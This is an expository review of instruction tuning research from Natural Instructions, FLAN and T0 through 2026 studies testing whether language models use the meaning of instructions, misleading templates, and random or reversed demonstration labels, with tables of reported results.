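In an early experiment, *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the guidelines that researchers had already written for the crowd workers behind nine datasets, most of them for question answering. They split the guidelines into their smallest steps, so that one dataset yielded separate tasks for writing a fact, combining two facts and writing a wrong answer. The collection, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. The instructions include a definition of the task (about 65 tokens on average), things to avoid, and good and bad examples. People could follow them well enough to get more than 96% of a sample right.

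Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a model with 140 million weights, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with a reference answer. BART scored 32 with the full instructions in its prompts and 13 with none. Training on more tasks raised the score only when the prompts contained instructions. The score of 13 is a weak baseline, though, because a model given only an input often can't tell what to do with it. BART averaged 66 when they trained it separately on each task's own examples.

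Different parts of the instructions helped with different tasks. For classification, the score with a one-sentence prompt was 7. Adding the definition raised it to 50, while adding good examples instead raised it only to 14. For question writing, examples raised the score from 27 to 53, while the definition raised it only to 35. Mishra and colleagues suggested that a model can easily imitate a few sample questions, but that a few examples define classes poorly.

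BART also beat GPT-3, which had no training on the tasks and scored 24 with the full instructions. But when Mishra and colleagues removed the bad examples from the prompts, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART 35. The 12 test tasks also closely resembled some of the 49 training tasks, because both sets came from the same six categories. When the researchers held out every question-writing task from training, BART scored only 17 on those tasks and GPT-3 scored 33.

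### How Wei and colleagues built FLAN

Wei and colleagues tried the idea on LaMDA-PT, a left-to-right base model from Google with 137 billion weights, about a thousand times as many as BART. They called the tuned version FLAN, for "Finetuned Language Net". They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

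Classification prompts end with the word OPTIONS and a list of the allowed answers, to limit how much probability the model gives to synonyms of those answers. A prompt for the cold soup review might read "The soup came cold and nobody apologised. Is this review positive or negative? OPTIONS: positive, negative".

The datasets differ greatly in size, and the largest would dominate the training if the program drew examples in proportion to size. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and counted at most 3,000 when setting how often to draw from it. With *n<sub>i</sub>* for the number of examples in dataset *i*, the probability of drawing from it is

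$$p_i=\frac{\min(n_i,\,3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\,3000)}$$

A dataset with 400,000 examples therefore supplies only 1.5 times as many training examples as one with 2,000, instead of 200 times as many.

Fine-tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the pretraining text, so nearly all of FLAN's knowledge of the world must come from pretraining.

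FLAN is a set of models. Wei and colleagues tuned one copy of LaMDA-PT without the NLI cluster to test NLI, and another without the translation cluster to test translation.

### FLAN's results

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and beat GPT-3 with demonstrations on ten. Both counts are based on the template that did best on each dataset's development data, so labelled examples of the held-out task were used to choose the prompt, though not to tune the model. Perez and colleagues had objected to this practice in few-shot work.

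The choice of template could greatly affect FLAN's score. On CommitmentBank, FLAN scored 83.9% with the best template and averaged 64.1% over all ten. GPT-3 scored 46.4% zero-shot and 82.1% with 32 demonstrations, so FLAN's best score beat both GPT-3 results, but its average beat only the zero-shot one.

Comparing FLAN with GPT-3 also mixes the effect of tuning with differences between the base models, so untuned LaMDA-PT is the better baseline for judging the tuning. On BoolQ, FLAN averaged 80.2%, far above zero-shot GPT-3, but LaMDA-PT already scored 81.0%. The table gives FLAN's average over templates, in BLEU for translation and in per cent for the other tasks. In StoryCloze, the task is to choose the right ending to a short story.

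| Dataset | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 71.6 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 83.2 |
| ANLI, second round | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 | 35.4 |

On SST-2, tuning raised the zero-shot score by more than 40 points, but five demonstrations did almost the same for the untuned model. The French result is similar. LaMDA-PT could already judge sentiment and translate French, but it needed to be shown which task to do and what form the answer should take. But on StoryCloze and ANLI, FLAN did better than the untuned model with or without demonstrations, so the tuning must have added something else. Demonstrations sometimes worked better than tuning. On WebNLG, where the model turns structured data into sentences, the untuned model with three demonstrations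 scored 68.3 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 50.6 for zero-shot FLAN.

FLAN did no better than LaMDA-PT on many tasks that already look like ordinary text. It beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven datasets for commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). The losses were small, such as from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a passage, and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande, a larger set of Winograd-style questions. Wei and colleagues reasoned that instructions are largely redundant when the task is to finish a sentence, because the model did the same thing in pretraining.

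"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also checked whether test examples had appeared in FLAN's pretraining text. Many had, at least in part, but FLAN generally did no worse on the examples without overlap. In ANLI's first two rounds, nearly every example overlapped, but almost always only in the premise, which doesn't reveal whether the newly written hypothesis follows from it.

### T0 and its pool of prompts

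Sanh and colleagues published T0 a few weeks after FLAN. It came out of BigScience, an open project with about 600 researchers. Unlike FLAN's templates, T0's came from a public call, to which 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. The templates had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker who had never done the task, and the organisers encouraged variety. In one template for testing paraphrase, the writer claims to be an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge. The collection, called the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 templates for 177 datasets when the paper came out.

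The base model was a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, a twelfth of FLAN's size. T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one part processes the prompt using the context on both sides of each word and a second part writes the answer from left to right. T5 had learned to fill gaps in text, so Sanh and colleagues used a version that had been pretrained further as an ordinary language model. They then tuned it on 39 datasets from the pool, with about eight templates each.

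Sanh and colleagues tested a single T0 model on four held-out tasks: NLI, coreference, completing sentences or stories, and telling apart the senses of a word. They chose NLI partly because people find it intuitive without being taught it. For each dataset, they reported the median score over all the templates, without selecting among them. They chose which saved version of the model to keep by its scores on the training tasks, so they used no labelled examples from the held-out tasks.

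T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. The table gives median accuracy in per cent for T0, for a smaller version with 3 billion weights, and for the untuned 11-billion-weight model. GPT-3's figures come from one prompt per dataset.

| Dataset | Untuned model | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 63.5 |
| CommitmentBank | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
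| StoryCloze | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| ANLI, second round | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 35.4 |
| Winogrande | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 | 70.2 |

The comparison may understate T0's lead. Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with the same ten templates as T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the template Brown and colleagues had used, and a median of 53.0% with the other nine, which is close to guessing. The published 63.5% probably came from the best prompt Brown and colleagues had found, whereas T0's 81.2% is what a user could expect from a typical prompt.

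T0's large gains over the untuned model are harder to interpret. The untuned model scored at or near chance on almost every dataset, even StoryCloze, where untuned GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT both scored around 80%. It may have been unable to use the prompts, in which case some of T0's gains come from learning to answer questions at all.

The 9 of 11 figure also leaves out LAMBADA, a task where a model supplies the last word of a passage. T0 did badly on it, scoring 18.7%, while a GPT-3 model of about the same size scored 72.5%. T0 reached 40.5% with GPT-3's cloze prompt and GPT-3's version of the data. Sanh and colleagues excluded the dataset because it requires an open-ended guess instead of a choice between answers, and because many of the passages were probably in GPT-3's training data. Those reasons are fair, but the result still shows that T0's advantage was mainly in choosing between given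 answers.

T0 did worse than GPT-3 on two of the 11 datasets, Winogrande and HellaSwag. Both consist of unfinished sentences or passages, so Sanh and colleagues used them to test Wei and colleagues' idea that instructions are redundant in such cases. Without instructions, T0's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, about the same as FLAN's. Its accuracy on Winogrande hardly changed, at 62.2%, so the idea explains only the HellaSwag result.

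Sanh and colleagues also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many researchers wrote to be new and difficult for language models. T0 scored higher than its untuned base model on all 14, but by less than two points on four of them. On syllogisms, for example, the score rose from 50.0% to 51.8%. The second-largest gain, from 38.3% to 64.7%, was on VitaminC, where the model judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. That task is similar to NLI, which earlier tests had shown T0 could do without training on it.

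### What counts as an unseen task

The three experiments differed in what counted as a new task. In the main test of Natural Instructions, a task was new if its own examples were absent from training, even when similar tasks were present. FLAN and T0 used a much stricter test, in which all tasks of the same kind had to be absent. The drop in BART's score when Mishra and colleagues held out a whole category suggests how much this difference can matter.

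Even under the strict rule, researchers must decide where one kind of task ends. Wei and colleagues left paraphrase out of the training data when they tested NLI, but T0's designers trained on it, arguing that entailment runs in one direction while paraphrase runs in both. One of them looked through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailed sentences that were also paraphrases. They also cited an experiment in which training on Quora question pairs before RTE lowered accuracy on RTE.

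The two groups' choices were reversed for sentence completion. Sanh and colleagues held it out of training because choosing a plausible next sentence is a kind of inference, so the task might be too similar to NLI. Wei and colleagues kept commonsense reasoning tasks, including StoryCloze and HellaSwag, in the training set of the model they tested on NLI.

A model can't simply reuse its paraphrase answers for NLI, but the tasks are still related. Both require a careful comparison of two sentences, so practice at one could help with the other. Sanh and colleagues also couldn't inspect every question-answering dataset for questions that amount to entailment or coreference. "Held out" is therefore best read as a matter of degree. T0's NLI scores are good evidence that tuning on related language tasks helps, but weaker evidence about tasks unlike any in the training set.

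### More tasks, more templates and no instructions

To find out what made the tuning work, Wei and colleagues held out the clusters for NLI, commonsense reasoning and factual questions the model must answer from memory, and tuned on one to seven of the others. They added the clusters with the most datasets first. Average scores on the held-out tasks rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and were still rising at seven. Because the order was fixed, the experiment can't show which clusters helped most. In a separate test with all seven clusters, using up to four datasets from each instead of one raised the average score by almost 10%.

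T0's results were less regular. Sanh and colleagues raised the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and wrote that the median rose on all five NLI datasets each time. Their full results contradict this for the first increase. With 49 datasets, the median fell on three of the five, including RTE, where it dropped from 81.2% to 65.0%. With 55 datasets, it was higher than with 39 on all five. More tasks seem to help overall, but adding a particular batch can hurt performance.

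The two groups also disagreed about templates. FLAN did about as well with one template per dataset as with ten. Wei and colleagues had expected variety to keep the model from depending on a particular wording, and they found the lack of an effect striking. T0 did benefit from variety:

| Average number of templates per dataset | RTE | CommitmentBank |
|---|---|---|
| None (no tuning) | 51.8 | 33.9 |
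| 1 | 79.2 | 50.9 |
| 5.7 | 74.9 | 64.3 |
| 8.0 | 81.2 | 78.6 |

Going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on eight of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between test prompts on seven. Adding templates that change the task, such as asking for a question that fits a given answer, raised the median on nine (last row). On RTE, though, a single template per dataset produced nearly all of the gain.

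Training on many tasks could also have improved FLAN even if the instructions did nothing. To test this, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned one version on inputs and outputs alone and another with only the task and dataset names before each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The table gives average scores on four held-out task clusters.

| In tuning | In testing | NLI | Reading comprehension | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
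|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Nothing | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

The two middle rows are somewhat unfair to the alternatives, because those models were given no instructions until the test. The last row is a better comparison, and FLAN still led by eight points on average. But the version with dataset names did better on NLI. Wei and colleagues attributed this to its score of 83.9% on the tiny CommitmentBank, where FLAN averaged 64.1%. That dataset accounts for the whole lead, since both models averaged about 54% on the other four NLI datasets. Instructions therefore helped a lot with reading comprehension, factual questions and translation, but apparently not with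 NLI. The experiment can't show whether the instructions helped because of their meaning. Other researchers later tested this by giving T0 misleading instructions.

Wei and colleagues' tests with soft prompts are better evidence of whether tuning teaches skills as well as a format. A soft prompt contains no words, so familiarity with the wording of instructions should help little. With 32 training examples, a soft prompt on RTE reached 52.4% with LaMDA-PT and 83.0% with FLAN, which again had no NLI data in its tuning. Part of that gap could still come from FLAN's tendency to give short answers. But FLAN still led 91.7% to 82.0% with the full training set, whose roughly 2,500 examples are plenty for learning to answer yes or no. This suggests some skill carried over from the other tasks.

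Instruction tuning and demonstrations also work well together. Adding up to 16 demonstrations to FLAN's prompts improved the average score on every task cluster and made the choice of template less important. On CommitmentBank, the average score across templates rose from 64.1% to 82.6%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4.

### Does instruction tuning harm small models?

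Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion and 68 billion weights. On the held-out tasks, tuning clearly helped the 68- and 137-billion-weight models but lowered the scores of the three smaller ones. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

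T0 has 11 billion weights, not many more than the largest model that tuning had harmed, yet tuning improved it a great deal. Sanh and colleagues said that tuning helped even at 3 billion weights, which is true of five of their 11 datasets, including RTE and StoryCloze. On the other six (the three rounds of ANLI, Winogrande, HellaSwag and the word-sense task), the 3-billion-weight T0 scored about as well as guessing.

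T0 was also less accurate than untuned T5 on two tasks new to both, algebra problems and online haggling, in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*. The accuracy figures are misleading, however, because the untuned model gave the same few answers most of the time, and these happened to be common ones. T0 had the higher F1 score, which takes every label into account.

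One of two possible reasons Sanh and colleagues gave for the disagreement with FLAN was that their templates were more varied. Their results count against this as the main reason, because a single template per dataset raised the RTE score from 51.8% to 79.2%.

The other was that T0's base model was an encoder-decoder that had learned by filling gaps, while FLAN's was a left-to-right model. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They pretrained several models on the same amount of the same text and tuned them all on T0's training data. The table gives their average accuracy on T0's 11 held-out datasets, where guessing scores 41.7%. The encoder-decoders have more weights but took about as much computation to train as the other models.

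| Design | Pretraining | Weights (billions) | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Next token | 4.8 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Left-to-right | Filling gaps | 4.8 | – | 50.3 |
| Single part, two-sided context for the prompt | Filling gaps | 4.8 | – | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Continuing a text | 11 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | Filling gaps | 11 | – | 60.6 |

T0's combination of an encoder-decoder and gap-filling training was clearly the best. Gap-filling didn't help the left-to-right model, and the encoder-decoder did worst when it had learned to continue texts instead. But the left-to-right model also gained nine points, although it was smaller than the 8-billion-weight model that FLAN's tuning had harmed. The base model's design can therefore explain why T0 gained so much, but not why FLAN's smaller models got worse.

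Later work supports the same reading. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), an encoder-decoder with 13 billion weights did better on held-out tasks than a left-to-right model with 176 billion, although tuning improved both. The idea that small models run out of capacity has less support. *The Flan Collection* (2023) tuned T5 models of five sizes on up to 1,836 tasks, and only the smallest stopped improving on held-out questions before the number of tasks reached its maximum. It therefore seems unlikely that 40 tasks would fill the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights.

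Another possible explanation is that the two groups measured the gain from different starting points. Sanh and colleagues gave the tuned and untuned models the same templates, and the untuned model scored so close to chance that tuning could hardly lower its score. Wei and colleagues gave untuned LaMDA-PT the prompts that Brown and colleagues had optimised for GPT-3, a stronger baseline. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With prompts modelled on GPT-3's and a wider set of tasks, their untuned left-to-right model scored 44.2%, against about 33% for chance, and tuning still raised its score to 50.4%, although a few of the test datasets were in the training data. The choice of held-out tasks may matter too, since a third of FLAN's test clusters consisted of commonsense tasks, on which tuning made little difference even for the largest model. Wang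 and colleagues also found that dropout during tuning had a large effect, so training details could also be responsible.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review for newcomers to the field, still reports FLAN's finding that tuning made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, and repeats the explanation about capacity. This describes FLAN accurately, but it would be wrong as a general rule about small models. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025), the tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights was clearly better at following instructions than its base model with demonstrations, though the gap was small for EuroLLM, which has 1.7 billion. The limit may be real for models trained on very little text. *CLASS-IT* (2025) tuned models that had trained on roughly as much language as a child meets, and found some benefit after further fine-tuning but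 no consistent zero-shot gain.

In mathematics, the pattern of 2021 has even reversed. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On the 500 problems of Math-500, tuning raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights from 29.0% to 67.2%. Above 70 billion weights, base models did about as well as tuned ones on these problems and better on the school-level word problems of GSM8K. But recent instruction tuning usually includes a lot of mathematics, so the small model's gain isn't evidence of transfer to a held-out task.

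## 2021 to 2026: Whether models use the meaning of a prompt

Wei and colleagues' experiments left open whether instructions helped FLAN because of their meaning. Many researchers assumed that an instruction helps a model much as it helps a person. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, illustrated this with a person who sees pairs of sentences, answers 0 or 1 for each pair, and gets a reward for each correct answer. The person would need many attempts to work out the rule, but very few if told to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. If models work the same way, a misleading or irrelevant instruction should help them much less than a good one.

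### Misleading and irrelevant templates

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for NLI, in five categories. In these examples, *P* is the premise and *H* the hypothesis:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | *P* Are we justified in saying that "*H*"? |
| Moderately misleading | *P* Can that be paraphrased as: "*H*"? |
| Extremely misleading | *P* is the sentiment positive? *H* |
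| Irrelevant | *P* If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "*H*"? |
| Empty | *P* *H* |

With 13 sets of label words, this made over 390 prompts, which they tested mainly on RTE. They fine-tuned ALBERT and several versions of T5 and T0 on 4 to 256 labelled examples, and put 16 examples in GPT-3's prompt. T0 suited the test because its instruction tuning had left out NLI.

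Irrelevant templates worked as well as good ones, for every model and any number of examples. The effect of misleading templates varied by model. T0 did worse with the extremely misleading ones, while ALBERT and the 3-billion-weight T5 did worse with the moderately misleading ones. GPT-3 did not do significantly worse with either kind. Almost every model did much worse with empty templates, so the models weren't ignoring the words around the two sentences.

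The labelled examples weaken this evidence because they also show what the task is. A person who had seen 32 solved pairs would probably ignore an irrelevant instruction too. Zero-shot prompts are a harder test because the template is the only clue to the task. The models without instruction tuning scored close to chance on them, so only the T0 models can be compared. The 3-billion-weight T0 did no better with good templates than with irrelevant or misleading ones. The 11-billion-weight version did better with good templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, but no better than with moderately misleading ones. Only T0++, a version of the same size tuned on more datasets, did significantly better with good templates than with each of the other four categories.

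Even T0++ scored 78% on RTE when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as when the template used "Are we justified in saying". The sentences in RTE are all grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the template put a remark about Middle English between the two sentences.

Webson and Pavlick therefore called instruction-tuned models "too robust". Steady accuracy is useful when two wordings mean the same thing, but if accuracy also stays steady when the question changes, the model is answering a question the user didn't ask. One of them checked 30 RTE pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. If a model were asked whether each pair was a paraphrase and took the question literally, its answers would match only about 14 of the 30 entailment labels. Yet the 11-billion-weight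 T0 did about as well with such questions as with good ones.

The label words mattered more than the instruction. With 32 examples and a good template, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant entailment than when "no" did. Models also learned much more slowly with arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog". They used the meaning of the label words, but that meaning could outweigh the rest of the prompt. The smaller T0 learned faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as labels than from a proper NLI instruction with "cat" and "dog". "Agree" and "disagree" worked less well than "yes" and "no", although they mean nearly the same here.

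Webson and Pavlick contrast this with an experiment in which adults learned an arbitrary pairing of quantities and shapes to 60% accuracy in 18 trials. With arbitrary label words, models using many of Webson and Pavlick's prompts hadn't reached 60% after 64 examples. The comparison is loose because judging which of two quantities is larger is much easier than NLI.

### Instruction tuning with stripped-down definitions

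Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested whether instruction tuning itself depends on meaningful instructions. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million weights on up to 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one version, they reduced the definition of each classification task to a list of its labels and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. The model tuned this way did almost as well as one tuned with the full definitions. In another version, they gave a wrong answer in each prompt's solved example. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task and made results only slightly worse with 200.

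Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with picking an allowed label at random, which gets 42.6% of the classification questions right. Untuned T5 gave an allowed label only 27% of the time and got 12.8% of the questions right. Tuning on a single example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy could have come from learning which answers were allowed. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, more than random guessing would explain.

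Kung and Peng's criticism applies less to FLAN and T0's published classification results, because rank classification already limits the model to the allowed answers. Learning the format therefore can't explain why T0 did far better than guessing on RTE. On Kung and Peng's classification tasks, T0 scored 34.0% when it could write anything and 51.3% when they restricted it to the labels.

The prompts with stripped-down definitions also contained two solved examples. The model could work out the task from those, so the full definition may have been redundant. Kung and Peng got a different result with Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model trained on a broad range of requests. When they stripped down the definitions at test time only, its word-overlap score on tasks with written answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Its accuracy on classification tasks fell much less, from 45.1% to 41.7%.

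In *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023), Yin, Vig and colleagues removed parts of task definitions. Scores dropped substantially only when they removed the description of the output, especially the labels. An automatic method could delete 60% of the words or word pieces without lowering the scores. But the list of labels is part of a definition's meaning and often reveals the task, so a model that relies on it is using some of the meaning.

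### Demonstrations with the wrong labels

Demonstrations allow a similar test. If a model learns the task from them, assigning their labels at random should ruin its accuracy.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3, with 16 demonstrations on as many as 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

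Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points when answers were scored in the usual way. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels helped little or not at all. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how the two are laid out together. They argued that, in a strict sense, the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt. They expected the same to hold for instructions, and cited Webson and Pavlick's results as partial support.

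*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* was a direct reply, and argued that the averages hid large differences between tasks. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, did up to 80 points better with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measures each task's sensitivity by fitting a line to accuracy *y* as the percentage *s* of correct labels changes:

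$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s$$

The slope *β*₁ averaged 0.309 across 17 datasets in the reply's main set-up. At that rate, making every label wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Random labels on a two-way task are right half the time, so they would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

The models could hardly do most of the tasks with a slope below 0.1 even with correct labels, and wrong labels can't do much harm to a model that is already guessing. Min and colleagues had already noted that several of their models were no better than guessing on many datasets. Many of their classification results also came from the "channel" method, which chooses the label that makes the input most probable. The reply found this method less sensitive to wrong labels than the usual one. Random labels therefore did little harm in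 some set-ups, but this is not true of prompting in general.

### Reversed labels

Random labels follow no rule, so it is arguably sensible for a model to ignore them. Reversing every label creates a consistent rule that contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested reversed labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using six two-way tasks with 16 demonstrations per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed demonstrations would score well below 50%.

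Small models' answers changed little. Text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model from a family trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% accuracy to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so it had largely adopted the new rule. Even the largest GPT-3 model fell no further than about chance. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning to reverse, large models lost little accuracy but small ones lost a lot. On RTE with these labels, Google's PaLM was at chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion.

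The instruction-tuned 8-billion-weight version of PaLM was better than the untuned one at learning an arbitrary rule, beating it by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". But with reversed labels, no tuned version fell clearly below chance, whereas untuned PaLM went as low as 31%. Tuning may have strengthened the model's reliance on the ordinary meanings of label words, because the tuning data nearly always uses them that way. The result for text-davinci-002 shows that training on instructions doesn't always have this effect.

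Smaller models still had difficulty following reversed labels in 2025. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reversed the labels for eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 92.5% on SST-2 when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were reversed, which is no better than guessing on a two-way task. The paper's main finding is that a "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for all models, but the rate is zero by definition because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

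Eight demonstrations may be too few, but adding more doesn't always solve the problem. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of demonstrations it tested for each task and model.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

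These findings are easier to reconcile if demonstrations can help in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the demonstrations show the model which familiar task to do, and it does the task using what it learned in pretraining. This can work without correct labels. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels, such as "foo" for a bad review.

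Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models and found that task recognition alone gave reasonable accuracy but didn't improve with larger models or more demonstrations, whereas task learning improved with both. A small model can therefore do well with random labels by recognizing the task, while a large model is more likely to learn the new rule when the labels are reversed. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that more competition went with worse in-context learning.

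Xie and colleagues proposed a mathematical account that is close to task recognition. In Min and colleagues' summary, the model uses the demonstrations to recover a hidden concept by Bayesian inference, that is, by revising the probabilities of several possibilities as evidence comes in. A simplified version has two possible tasks. Task *A* is ordinary sentiment classification, and task *B* is the same with the labels reversed. After demonstrations *D*, consisting of inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, the odds of *B* against *A* are

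$$\frac{P(B\mid D)}{P(A\mid D)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}$$

Suppose the odds of *B* start at 1 to 99, and each task produces its own correct label 90% of the time. Each reversed label multiplies the odds by 9, and each ordinary label divides them by 9. The probability of *B* is 0.08 after one reversed demonstration, 0.45 after two and 0.88 after three, so the model should switch. With 16 random labels, eight right and eight wrong, the factors cancel and the odds return to 1 to 99. The model would go on classifying sentiment as usual, which fits Min and colleagues' results.

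The sketch fits the effect of model size less well. Jerry Wei and colleagues point out that larger models presumably have a stronger initial preference for the ordinary task, which should make them slower to switch unless they draw much more from each demonstration. The sketch also doesn't account for the order of the demonstrations, which has no effect on the product in the formula. Zhao and colleagues found that order can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Krishna Kumar also cites later research that found in-context learning inconsistent with Bayesian inference. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) uses a different Bayesian model, based on next-token probabilities, and argues that it is consistent with how large models adapt to reversed labels.

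### Instructions against habits and examples

Instructions can also state a reversed rule. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023), some prompts tell the model to answer "negative" for a positive review. A model that only recognises the task will give the usual answer, so these prompts can show whether a model uses the instruction.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran this kind of test on five sizes of Qwen3.5, a recent family of open models. They told the models to choose a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, to give the opposite sentiment, or to return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their failure rate counts only questions that the model got right under normal instructions:

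$$\text{failure rate}=P(\text{usual answer when told to deviate}\mid\text{correct under normal instructions})$$

If a model normally gets 90 questions right and still gives the usual answer to 45 of them when told not to, its failure rate is 50%. The table gives the rates in per cent, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

| Weights (billions) | Reading questions (RACE) | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
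|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model could do the reading questions and the film reviews but almost always ignored the change in the instruction. The largest model nearly always followed the change on those two tasks, which is strong evidence that it used the instruction's meaning. But the improvement with size wasn't smooth, because on arithmetic the largest model gave the usual answer more often than the next-largest did, although it was much better at solving the problems.

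Later text in the prompt can also undo an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". Across 870 word pairs, this raised the average probability of the substitute word, as in "The cat chased the tiny gray letter", from 0% to 59%. Adding an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made the usual word more likely than the substitute again. The same sentence had little effect without the instruction, so repetition of "mouse" doesn't seem to explain the reversal. But the instruction covered only how to interpret "letter", while the test measured which word the model wrote, so writing "mouse" is arguably correct.

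*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested whether 13 larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, follow an instruction when demonstrations contradict it. For example, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA", but the conversation then contains 1 to 50 replies, attributed to the model, that all say "EU". Other tests used longer and more varied answers, such as translations into the wrong language. The table shows how often, in per cent, some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

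| Model | Fixed phrases | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10 or 17 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

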